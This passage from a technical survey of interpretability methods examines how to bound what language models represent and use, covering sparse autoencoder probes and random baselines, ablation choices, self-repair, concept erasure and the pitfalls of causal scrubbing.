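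The chosen latent would score about 50% on 100 new sentences. The researcher should therefore choose the latent using one set of examples and report its score on another. A larger selection set also helps, because with 1,000 sentences the best of the 16,384 latents would score only about 56% by chance.

Many real latents are rarely active, which keeps their accuracy on balanced data near 50%, and many overlap. Choosing among them therefore usually inflates accuracy less than choosing among independent coin tosses would. Trying several SAEs, layers and activation thresholds increases the inflation again.

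### Ordinary probes as the reference

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes instead of a supervised dictionary. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and mainly took activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, it selected the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes in the training data, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. The ordinary probes, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, were trained on the activation itself.

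To imitate a researcher who can try every method, they picked the one with the best validation AUC for each task and recorded its test AUC. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might guide a probe towards the right concept. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as texts in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

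An SAE probe is a labelled estimate, since labels determine both which latents it uses and how it weights them. It is still useful to compare its score with an ordinary probe's. If the ordinary probe does much better on the same task, the information is in the activation but the selected latents don't make it easy to read. The SAE probe can also do better than a linear probe on the raw activation, because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

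*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines several tests of SAEs in a standard benchmark. One test trains a probe on the single latent, or the few latents, that best separate two classes. In another, one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. The benchmark later added the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

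*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that small differences on this benchmark may mean little. Chanin ran the tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The original one-latent probe averaged 72.2% accuracy, and he calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.5 percentage points to be reliably different. For the 113-task version, 0.4 points is enough. Two other tests, which ablate latents and measure the effect on separate probes, gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends against using them at all. The 113-task version was the most reliable, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of one design.

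### SAEs with frozen random parts

A high score might also come from the dictionary's size rather than anything the SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this first on synthetic data with known true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

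In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained at least about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that generated the data.

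Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. The first version froze the decoder's directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The last version froze the encoder's directions at random values, so training could change the threshold at which a latent became active but not the direction it responded to.

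These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-latent probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained version 0.90 on a separate test of how well short descriptions predict a latent's activity.

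Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The lack of a statistically significant difference between 0.69 and 0.72 supports this conclusion. But no baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came closest in probing but was far behind in editing, while the reverse was true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

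The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and the probe uses only that information. The frozen decoder in the table also had random directions drawn to match how real activations vary. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, its probing accuracy fell to 0.67.

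The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also change considerably. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder's editing score of 0.73 therefore doesn't measure how well random directions perform.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a lower estimate based on when a latent is active. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so latents that responded to random directions gave about three-fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Testing on new examples doesn't remove this effect, because a random direction can genuinely correlate with a property, and among 73,728 of them a few will correlate fairly strongly.

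A latent that does well on new data still gives a lower bound on the information present, wherever it came from. The score doesn't show that the model has a unit for the property, because a random direction could achieve a similar score. To support that claim, a researcher would need a score well above those of the frozen baselines and evidence from interventions.

Makelov and colleagues got a clearer result with a frozen decoder in 2024. Their task SAEs with frozen directions were much worse at editing than the fully trained ones, and about as good as the SAEs trained on web text. The results may differ because their dictionaries had 1,024 latents instead of 73,728, and their edits changed at most six latents. Both make it harder to succeed with random directions.

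### Poor dictionary or poor inference

An SAE can fall short because its directions are wrong or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used synthetic data with known directions. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that works out the best strengths for each activation from scratch, by repeatedly adjusting them to minimise

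½‖a − Wf‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where W is a fixed dictionary. They ran this solver with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle, and with the dictionary the SAE had learned. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

oracle − SAE = (oracle − solver with SAE dictionary) + (solver with SAE dictionary − SAE)

The first part comes from the dictionary and the second from the encoder's inference. Each score is the average correlation between the recovered and true strengths, after matching each latent to a concept.

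The oracle scored at least 0.95 with 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the problem was solvable. The SAEs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4, and using the solver with their dictionaries made little difference. For example, if the oracle scored 0.95, the solver with an SAE's dictionary 0.40, and the SAE itself 0.35, the dictionary would account for 0.55 of the SAE's shortfall and inference for 0.05. The main exception was the TopK SAE on small problems. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but this advantage disappeared with 5,000.

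The second part can be small even when the encoder works badly, because if the directions are wrong, perfect inference would also recover little. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active at a time, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, fewer than 1% of which were correct.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries with a classical method that alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the directions. The method worked well on smaller problems but failed at 5,000 concepts or more, so they regard learning large dictionaries as the main open problem.

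In one case from the same experiments, a labelled linear probe was not an upper bound. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether methods could detect a concept when it appeared with concepts it had never appeared with in training. With up to 500 concepts, the classical dictionary reached 92% accuracy and the linear probe 83%. The dictionary was learned without labels, although the final classifier used them.

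A linear method is at a disadvantage when a model packs many concepts into few dimensions. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, theory suggests that a nonlinear method needs on the order of 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. These figures omit constant factors, so they indicate only the scale of the difference.

A real model has no true dictionary, so the shortfall can't be split in this way and only the scores can be compared. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical dictionary averaged 95.8%, a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. All three methods ended with a classifier trained on labels, and the test data wasn't designed to include new combinations of concepts.

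### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. If a researcher already has labels for a property, a probe is the obvious tool. An SAE is meant to find properties that nobody thought to label, and there is no supervised dictionary for those properties to compare it with. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which could unfairly penalize a dictionary that describes the model well in terms other than their three attributes.

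Their SAEs did reveal details that the earlier study of the task had not reported. For instance, one attention head had many latents for whether a name is usually male or female, which was not among the three attributes. The supervised dictionary couldn't have shown this, because it contains only what its designers put in. The negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues don't rule out such uses, and both groups say their criticism has limits.

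Still, an easy description is not enough to show that a latent reveals something about the model. The SAEs with frozen parts also had latents with sensible descriptions, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs could help identify mislabelled data and misleading cues, but simpler methods gave similar results. An unexpected latent is best treated as a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher can write down the property the latent suggests, label new examples independently of the latent, and compare the latent with a probe and a frozen baseline on those examples.

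The reply is also little help to a bracketing argument, whose upper and lower estimates are meaningful only once the property is specified. If an SAE has no latent for that property, the reason could be occlusion or splitting, so the missing latent doesn't show that the model fails to represent the property.

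## Bounding what the model uses with ablations

The effect of an ablation on the output is an imperfect measure of the ablated part's importance, though researchers often use it as one. The value they insert can itself change the output, and the output may barely change if another part of the model takes over the ablated part's role.

### What to put in place of the missing part

A researcher who ablates an attention head has to put something in its place, because the later layers will read whatever numbers they find there. The main options are:

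- zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero;
- mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over many inputs;
- resample ablation, which uses its output on another, random input;
- optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation because replacing a component's value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a model might have two possible inputs and two answers, and choose its answer entirely from one component. If that component's information disappeared, the model should give each answer probability 1/2, which diverges from its original output by 1 bit. If the researcher instead inserts the component's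 value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite.

It takes only a few lines to prove that optimal ablation does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average damage when the researcher inserts the same constant a on every input, and let a* be the constant that makes g smallest. Zero and mean ablation each insert one particular constant, so their damage is at least g(a*). Resample ablation inserts a random value A that does not depend on the current input. In the cases where A equals a, the average damage is g(a), so the overall damage is an average of such values, and an average can't be below the minimum:

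damage = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

The same argument covers every replacement that is independent of the input. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. That value still carries information about the current sentence, so it could do less damage than any constant. The argument also applies only to the measure of damage that the constant minimises, which for Li and Janson is the divergence from the intact model's output.

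Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small and the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. For the median component among the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the inserted value rather than from the missing information. The true share may be larger, because they searched for each constant by gradient descent and may not have found the best one.

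The choice of replacement can also change how good a whole explanation looks. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand a set of connections, or circuit, for this task. To test it, one keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, automated searches found smaller circuits that caused 84% to 85% less damage than the one found by hand, which makes the earlier work look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size caused only 29% less damage.

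The value g(a*) is a lower bound on the damage from any input-independent replacement, but not on the component's importance. It can overstate importance because some spoofing may remain. If the later layers respond to every possible constant with one confident answer, no constant can produce the 50/50 output that pure deletion would give. It can also understate importance, because if a second component does the same job, g(a*) may be zero even though the first component produced the answer in the intact model.

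### Two circuits that reverse the result

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two small circuits in which components A and B feed an output. An experimenter can test A in two directions. For removal, she runs the model on a normal prompt and overwrites A with its activation from an altered prompt on which the model fails. For restoration, she runs the model on the altered prompt and overwrites A with its activation from the normal one. If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the effects of A are:

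| Circuit | Removing A from the intact model | Restoring A to the disabled model |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both A and B are needed | 1 | 0 |

If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, B still produces it when A is ablated, and restoring A alone repairs a model in which both were ablated. If both are needed, ablating A breaks the output, but restoring A doesn't help while B is still ablated.

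The Shapley value, a common definition of importance, averages A's contribution over every order in which the components could be added one at a time. With two components, A's contribution is the restoration effect if it is added first and the removal effect if it is added last. The Shapley value is therefore the midpoint of the two effects, which is 1/2 in both circuits. Removal and restoration always bracket it, but removal gives the lower figure in one circuit and the upper figure in the other, so a researcher who doesn't know the circuit can't say in advance which effect is the lower bound and which is the upper.

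With three components, the two estimates can fail to bracket the Shapley value. Suppose the output is correct exactly when at least two of the three components work. Removing one component from the intact model doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring one to a fully disabled model. Both estimates are therefore 0, while each component's Shapley value is 1/3.

Restoration also attributes the work of earlier components to later ones. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output fully repairs the prediction because that output already reflects what the head did, but restoring the head alone has no effect. Removal identifies both the head and the neuron.

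In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the connections between components in GPT-2 Small by both removing and restoring them. They classed connections that only removal detected as jointly necessary, those that only restoration detected as interchangeable, and those that both detected as additive. Interchangeable connections almost always came from components with the same function. As a check, they removed one or two connections of each type. Removing two jointly necessary connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing one interchangeable connection did little. This check is partly circular, because they had used similar interventions to classify the connections. The classes also depend on the cut-offs. If one method keeps many more connections than the other, additive connections are misclassified, so Chen and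 colleagues kept roughly equal numbers from each.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as circuits of the same size found by removal alone. But deleting the combined circuits from the model did more damage, because the removal-only circuits had left out backup routes that the model could still use.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Spare routes are common in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which trains a model to work with parts missing. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second layer made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

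Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the correct word's logit. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They tested every head in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, repair was partial on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

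Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the model dividing the final activation by a measure of its size before computing the logits, a step that involves no other head or layer. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so this division amplifies what remains. For one head in a smaller model, zero ablation often raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word.

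Ablating only one group of heads can be misleading, because others may compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated GPT-2 Small's three main name-copying heads on the name-completion task. The margin between the correct and the competing name changed by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads made up for the loss. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

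Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements on the intact model may not reveal a backup. They constructed a case in which a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one has no effect. The two differ only after the main components are removed. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The researcher must already know the main heads to use this method.

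Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, that the apparent repair was already present before the ablation. They gave four newer models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in only one fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and the wrong answer.

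They then varied the change gradually. A dose λ of 1 leaves the neurons alone, 0 puts them halfway between their values for the two statements, and −1 gives them the opposite statement's values. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 0 and γ is −2. In the intact model, this component lowers the margin by 2. At λ = 0 it doesn't lower the margin at all, so the ablation seems to have made the component contribute 2 units of help, even though it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons in this way. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others well. All 81 components affect words for truth or falsity, so they were not a random sample,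 and the proportion that work against the main neurons may be different elsewhere.

This also means that zero, mean and resample ablation are the same kind of intervention at different strengths, and the strength of each depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. Two ablation methods can therefore give different results for the same component even if neither pushes the model into unusual behaviour.

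Both mechanisms probably exist. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small, attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. When the main heads are removed, these two suppress less because there is less to suppress. The study also describes backup heads that work differently and do little until the main heads are missing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the sources of self-repair separately in the larger GPT-2 XL. With ten heads set to zero, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from the remaining components contributing more. The rest came from weaker suppression and the final division.

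The bound depends on why removing a head causes only a small fall. If a counterweight was already cancelling part of the head's contribution, the small fall is the head's actual net effect, and its direct effect overestimates it. If a dormant backup has taken over, the small fall understates what the head did in the intact model. Researchers can distinguish these cases by ablating the head at several strengths or removing it together with the suspected backups, but not by ablating the head once on its own.

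### Activations the model never produces

An ablated model may also fail because the ablation gave it an activation unlike any it normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, so that the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper reports similar departures from natural activations in real models with three common methods: adding an average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs.

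Some departures are harmless because moving the activation in those directions doesn't affect the later layers. Others switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand to show this. It has two kinds of class-A input and two kinds of class-B input, and a positive score means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation makes the score positive. For one kind of class-B input, however, the whole score then comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the positive score does not show that the network normally uses this difference to distinguish A from B.

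In the same network, the two class-A activations score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. Mean ablation can insert an equally unnatural average.

In a removal experiment, such effects usually make the damage too large. In a restoration or editing experiment, they can make a component seem able to produce a behaviour that it doesn't normally produce. Both errors lead to overestimates of what the model uses. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones and repeating the experiment in other contexts, since an alteration that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another. They also reduced this distance, without losing accuracy, by penalising it when training the subspace method, but they note that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden routes.

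Li and Janson doubt that staying in the normal range is the right standard. The other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that has never occurred in the model. Most such combinations may be harmless. Conversely, an ordinary value taken from another input can give the model false information, as in their example with two answers.

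A control can show whether the size of the change explains an ablation's effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation by other blocks depended on the missing block's content, not on the size of the change.

### Erasing one property

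Ablating a head removes everything it carries. To measure the use of one property, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural, researchers try to erase only that property. One method is amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the direction the probe uses, and repeat until linear probes fail. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the property, they conclude that the model was using the property.

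Such an erasure can remove too much or too little. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts an example from Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that probes are unreliable for removing concepts. A model represents the next verb along two axes, one for which verb it is and one for whether it is singular or plural. In the model's text, 70% of the verbs are the singular "goes" and 30% are the plural "walk". Deleting the singular–plural axis is the correct erasure, but a probe can still infer grammatical number from which verb it is, recovering the full 0.88 bits of information about number. A researcher who keeps erasing until no probe succeeds will also delete which verb it is.

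Guerner and colleagues avoid this by breaking the correlation. They combine the deleted part of one activation with the remaining part of another, and measure the information in the model's own next-word probabilities instead of training a probe. This gives four ratios, each of which would be 1 for a perfect erasure. They calculated them for a standard linear erasure method on GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with verb number in English, gender in French, and opinions in restaurant reviews:

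| Ratio | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of the property's information that the remaining part no longer carries | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | Share of the property's information that the deleted part carries alone | 0.50 |
| Containment | How free the deleted part is of other information about the next word | 0.77 |
| Stability | Share of the other information that the remaining part keeps | 0.83 |

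If an erasure leaves some of the property behind, the model can still use it, so performance falls too little, while removing other information makes it fall too much. With average erasure and stability both below 1, both errors can occur and the net error can go either way. For English verb number, though, stability was about 1 in both models while erasure was 0.78 and 0.76, so an estimate of use from that erasure is more likely to be too low. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining information was due to correlated features or to a nonlinear representation.

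These ratios depend on combining parts of two activations, which creates some activations that the model would never compute. The combination still had the intended effect for English verb number. With the part for the opposite number inserted, the models chose the matching verb form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. For French gender, where the erasure ratio was only 0.57, the combination did not have the intended effect.

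One could try to bound how much a model uses a property with two erasures, one narrow enough to remove nothing else and one broad enough to remove all of it. The narrow erasure gives a lower estimate only if the altered activation doesn't hurt performance for other reasons, and the broad one gives an upper estimate only if removing more never improves performance. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that removing some attention heads does improve performance, because those heads consistently lower it. A broad erasure that also removes such a head's contribution could therefore reduce performance less than a narrow one.

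### What to report about an ablation

The write-up should state the replacement value and, if possible, give results for more than one. If mean ablation does much more damage than optimal ablation, much of that damage came from the inserted value. A random change of the same size is another useful control.

The scope of an ablation result includes the components, layers, token positions and prompts. When activations are copied between two prompts to remove or restore information, only what differs between the prompts can have an effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. Neither result provides much evidence about the other question.

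The same effect can look large or negligible depending on the metric. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy doesn't change until the leading answer does. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong answer. In restoration experiments, however, the disabled model often gives the wrong answer the higher logit, so any change that merely makes it less certain looks like a partial repair. Reporting the two logits separately makes such cases visible.

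Finally, researchers should report the effects of both removing and restoring a component. A small removal effect with a large restoration effect suggests that the model has a substitute for the component. The opposite pattern suggests that the component works only together with others. If both effects are small, the component may still matter as part of a group, and researchers have to remove or restore whole groups to find out.

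## Testing a whole explanation with causal scrubbing

An ablation tests a claim about one component or group of components. A full explanation of a model also covers what each component computes and how the results combine into an answer. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for testing all of these claims at once and getting a single number. The method swaps activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

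### A hypothesis with three nodes

Suppose a small network reads three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and predicts whether a label is true or false. Components A, B and C each read all three numbers, and component D combines their outputs into the prediction. A researcher thinks the network works like this:

- A′: is z₁ greater than 3?
- B′: is z₂ greater than 3?
- D′: is the answer to A′ or B′ (or both) yes?

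The researcher maps A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D. Nothing maps to C, so under this hypothesis neither C nor z₃ matters. The map only pairs nodes with components, so it doesn't specify which activation of A stands for "yes".

If the hypothesis is right, any two inputs with the same answer to A′ are interchangeable as far as A is concerned. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together, working backwards from the output:

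1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The network will never see these numbers, but its prediction will be scored against this label.
2. For D, draw an input with the same answer to D′, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A′, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, separately draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on B′, such as (9, 2, 6). For C, draw any input at all.
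4. Give A the 4 from its new input, but take its z₂ and z₃ from yet another random input, since A should ignore them. In the same way, give B the 2 and random values for the rest.
5. Run A, B and C on these numbers, pass their outputs to D, and compute the loss against the label "true".

D's prediction now depends on numbers from five different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, A still signals yes, B still signals no, and the network should still predict "true". The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many repetitions of this procedure.

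Resample ablation of a single component is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis is that the component doesn't matter. When a component feeds several later ones, scrubbing gives each later component a separate copy of it with its own inputs, so the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The method uses a hypothesis only to decide which inputs are equivalent, so replacing "greater than 3" with "at most 3" in A′ would lead to the same swaps at A. If no other input in the dataset has the required property, an input can only replace itself, which leaves that part of the hypothesis untested.

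### What 0% and 100% stand for

Chan and colleagues convert the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, so a score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the inputs while the labels stay in place. The hypothesis that the model's answers are unrelated to its inputs would score 0%.

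A shuffled model does worse than someone who knows nothing about the input and guesses sensibly, because the shuffled answers are as confident as the original ones. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the model's guesses, including their confidence.

### The parenthesis checker

They first applied causal scrubbing to a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. On the test data, where 26% of the strings were balanced, the model's loss was 0.0003 and its accuracy was 99.99%.

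A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The string "())(" passes this count test but fails the order test. From earlier work, the researchers thought that two heads passed on the result of the count test and a third passed on the result of the order test. They then made the hypothesis more accurate and more specific:

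| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count test, one the order test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| As above, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus how the third head checks the order | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All of these together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

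A more specific hypothesis usually permits more swaps, so any mistakes in it lower the score more. But the first score, 88%, did not reveal that the hypothesis had left out a check on the opening parenthesis. When the researchers specified that the count heads depend on one early head, the hypothesis also recovered 88%, but replacing that head's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so this 88% is weaker evidence than it appears.

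The shuffled loss was 4.30, so the last score is (4.30 − 1.22)/(4.30 − 0.0003) = 72%. Now consider a predictor that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced". With natural logarithms, its loss is

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.573

This is less than half the scrubbed loss. On the loss-recovered scale, the constant guess would score 87%.

Both figures are correct. The scrubbed model was right more often than a predictor that always answers "unbalanced" (82% against 74%), but it was very confident when it was wrong. If its correct answers added no loss, its wrong answers would have an average loss of 1.22/0.18 = 6.8, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 0.1%. Shuffling produces even more of these confident errors, so the loss at the 0% end of the scale is far higher than that of a constant guess.

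One of the researchers later acknowledged that the table should have included the constant guess, but argued that the result was still meaningful because scrubbing preserves the model's high confidence. The researcher expected a version with rescaled confidence to do much better than the constant guess. Rescaling can beat the constant guess because, at the reported accuracy, giving a probability of 82% to whichever answer the scrubbed model prefers would result in a loss of 0.47. A critic replied that other people have little reason to care about results worse than a constant guess unless the researchers justify them at length.

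If the constant guess defined 0%, the same experiment would score −113%, or 18% after this rescaling. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* warns that loss recovered is not very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%. A few months after publication, one author wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers.

### What a low or high score shows

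If a hypothesis is exactly right, the permitted swaps preserve everything the answer depends on, and the score is 100% apart from sampling error. A score clearly different from 100% therefore counts against the hypothesis on that dataset. But a score of 72%, for example, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of the model's behaviour that the hypothesis explains, because we can't infer what 72% means from the fact that an exactly right hypothesis scores 100%.

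A low score can still help researchers find mistakes in an explanation. Chan and colleagues also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "B". A simple account of how the heads get their information scored only 35% in a two-layer model. When the researchers expanded the account to include more routes through the model, the score rose to 86%.

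High scores are harder to interpret, because a false hypothesis can make the scrubbed model score higher than the real one. In an example from the appendix, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. On easy questions, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and averages 0.5. On hard questions, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the model averages 0.25.

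Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the model gives the correct answer on hard questions and its guess on easy ones. Scrubbing replaces each hard question with one that should have the same answer under this claim. Half the time, the replacement is an easy question on which the model guesses the bit the hard question requires, which earns 10 points. The average on hard questions rises to 5, the average on easy ones falls to 0.25, and the overall average becomes 2.6. This is 273% when measured against shuffled answers, as in the formula for loss recovered.

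In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. It did well on some tasks. For example, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses for a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, and the scrubbed loss generally increased with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

They also built a case in which errors cancel. The inputs are three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the task is to add all four numbers. The program does this but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random, with these results:

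| Actual last number | Replacement | Error | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 25% |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 25% |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 25% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 25% |

The average error is still 2, and the hypothesis scores 100%. Looking at individual inputs would reveal the problem, because the average error is 3 when the last number is −1 and 1 when it is +1. The mean squared error would too, since scrubbing raises it from 4 to 6.

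In Scheurer and colleagues' other example of cancellation, a program returns the first of two bits when it should compute their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Testing the hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the average error at 0.5, which they count as full recovery. But shuffled answers also have an error of 0.5, so loss recovered is 0/0, which is undefined, and this makes the example less clear than the sum.

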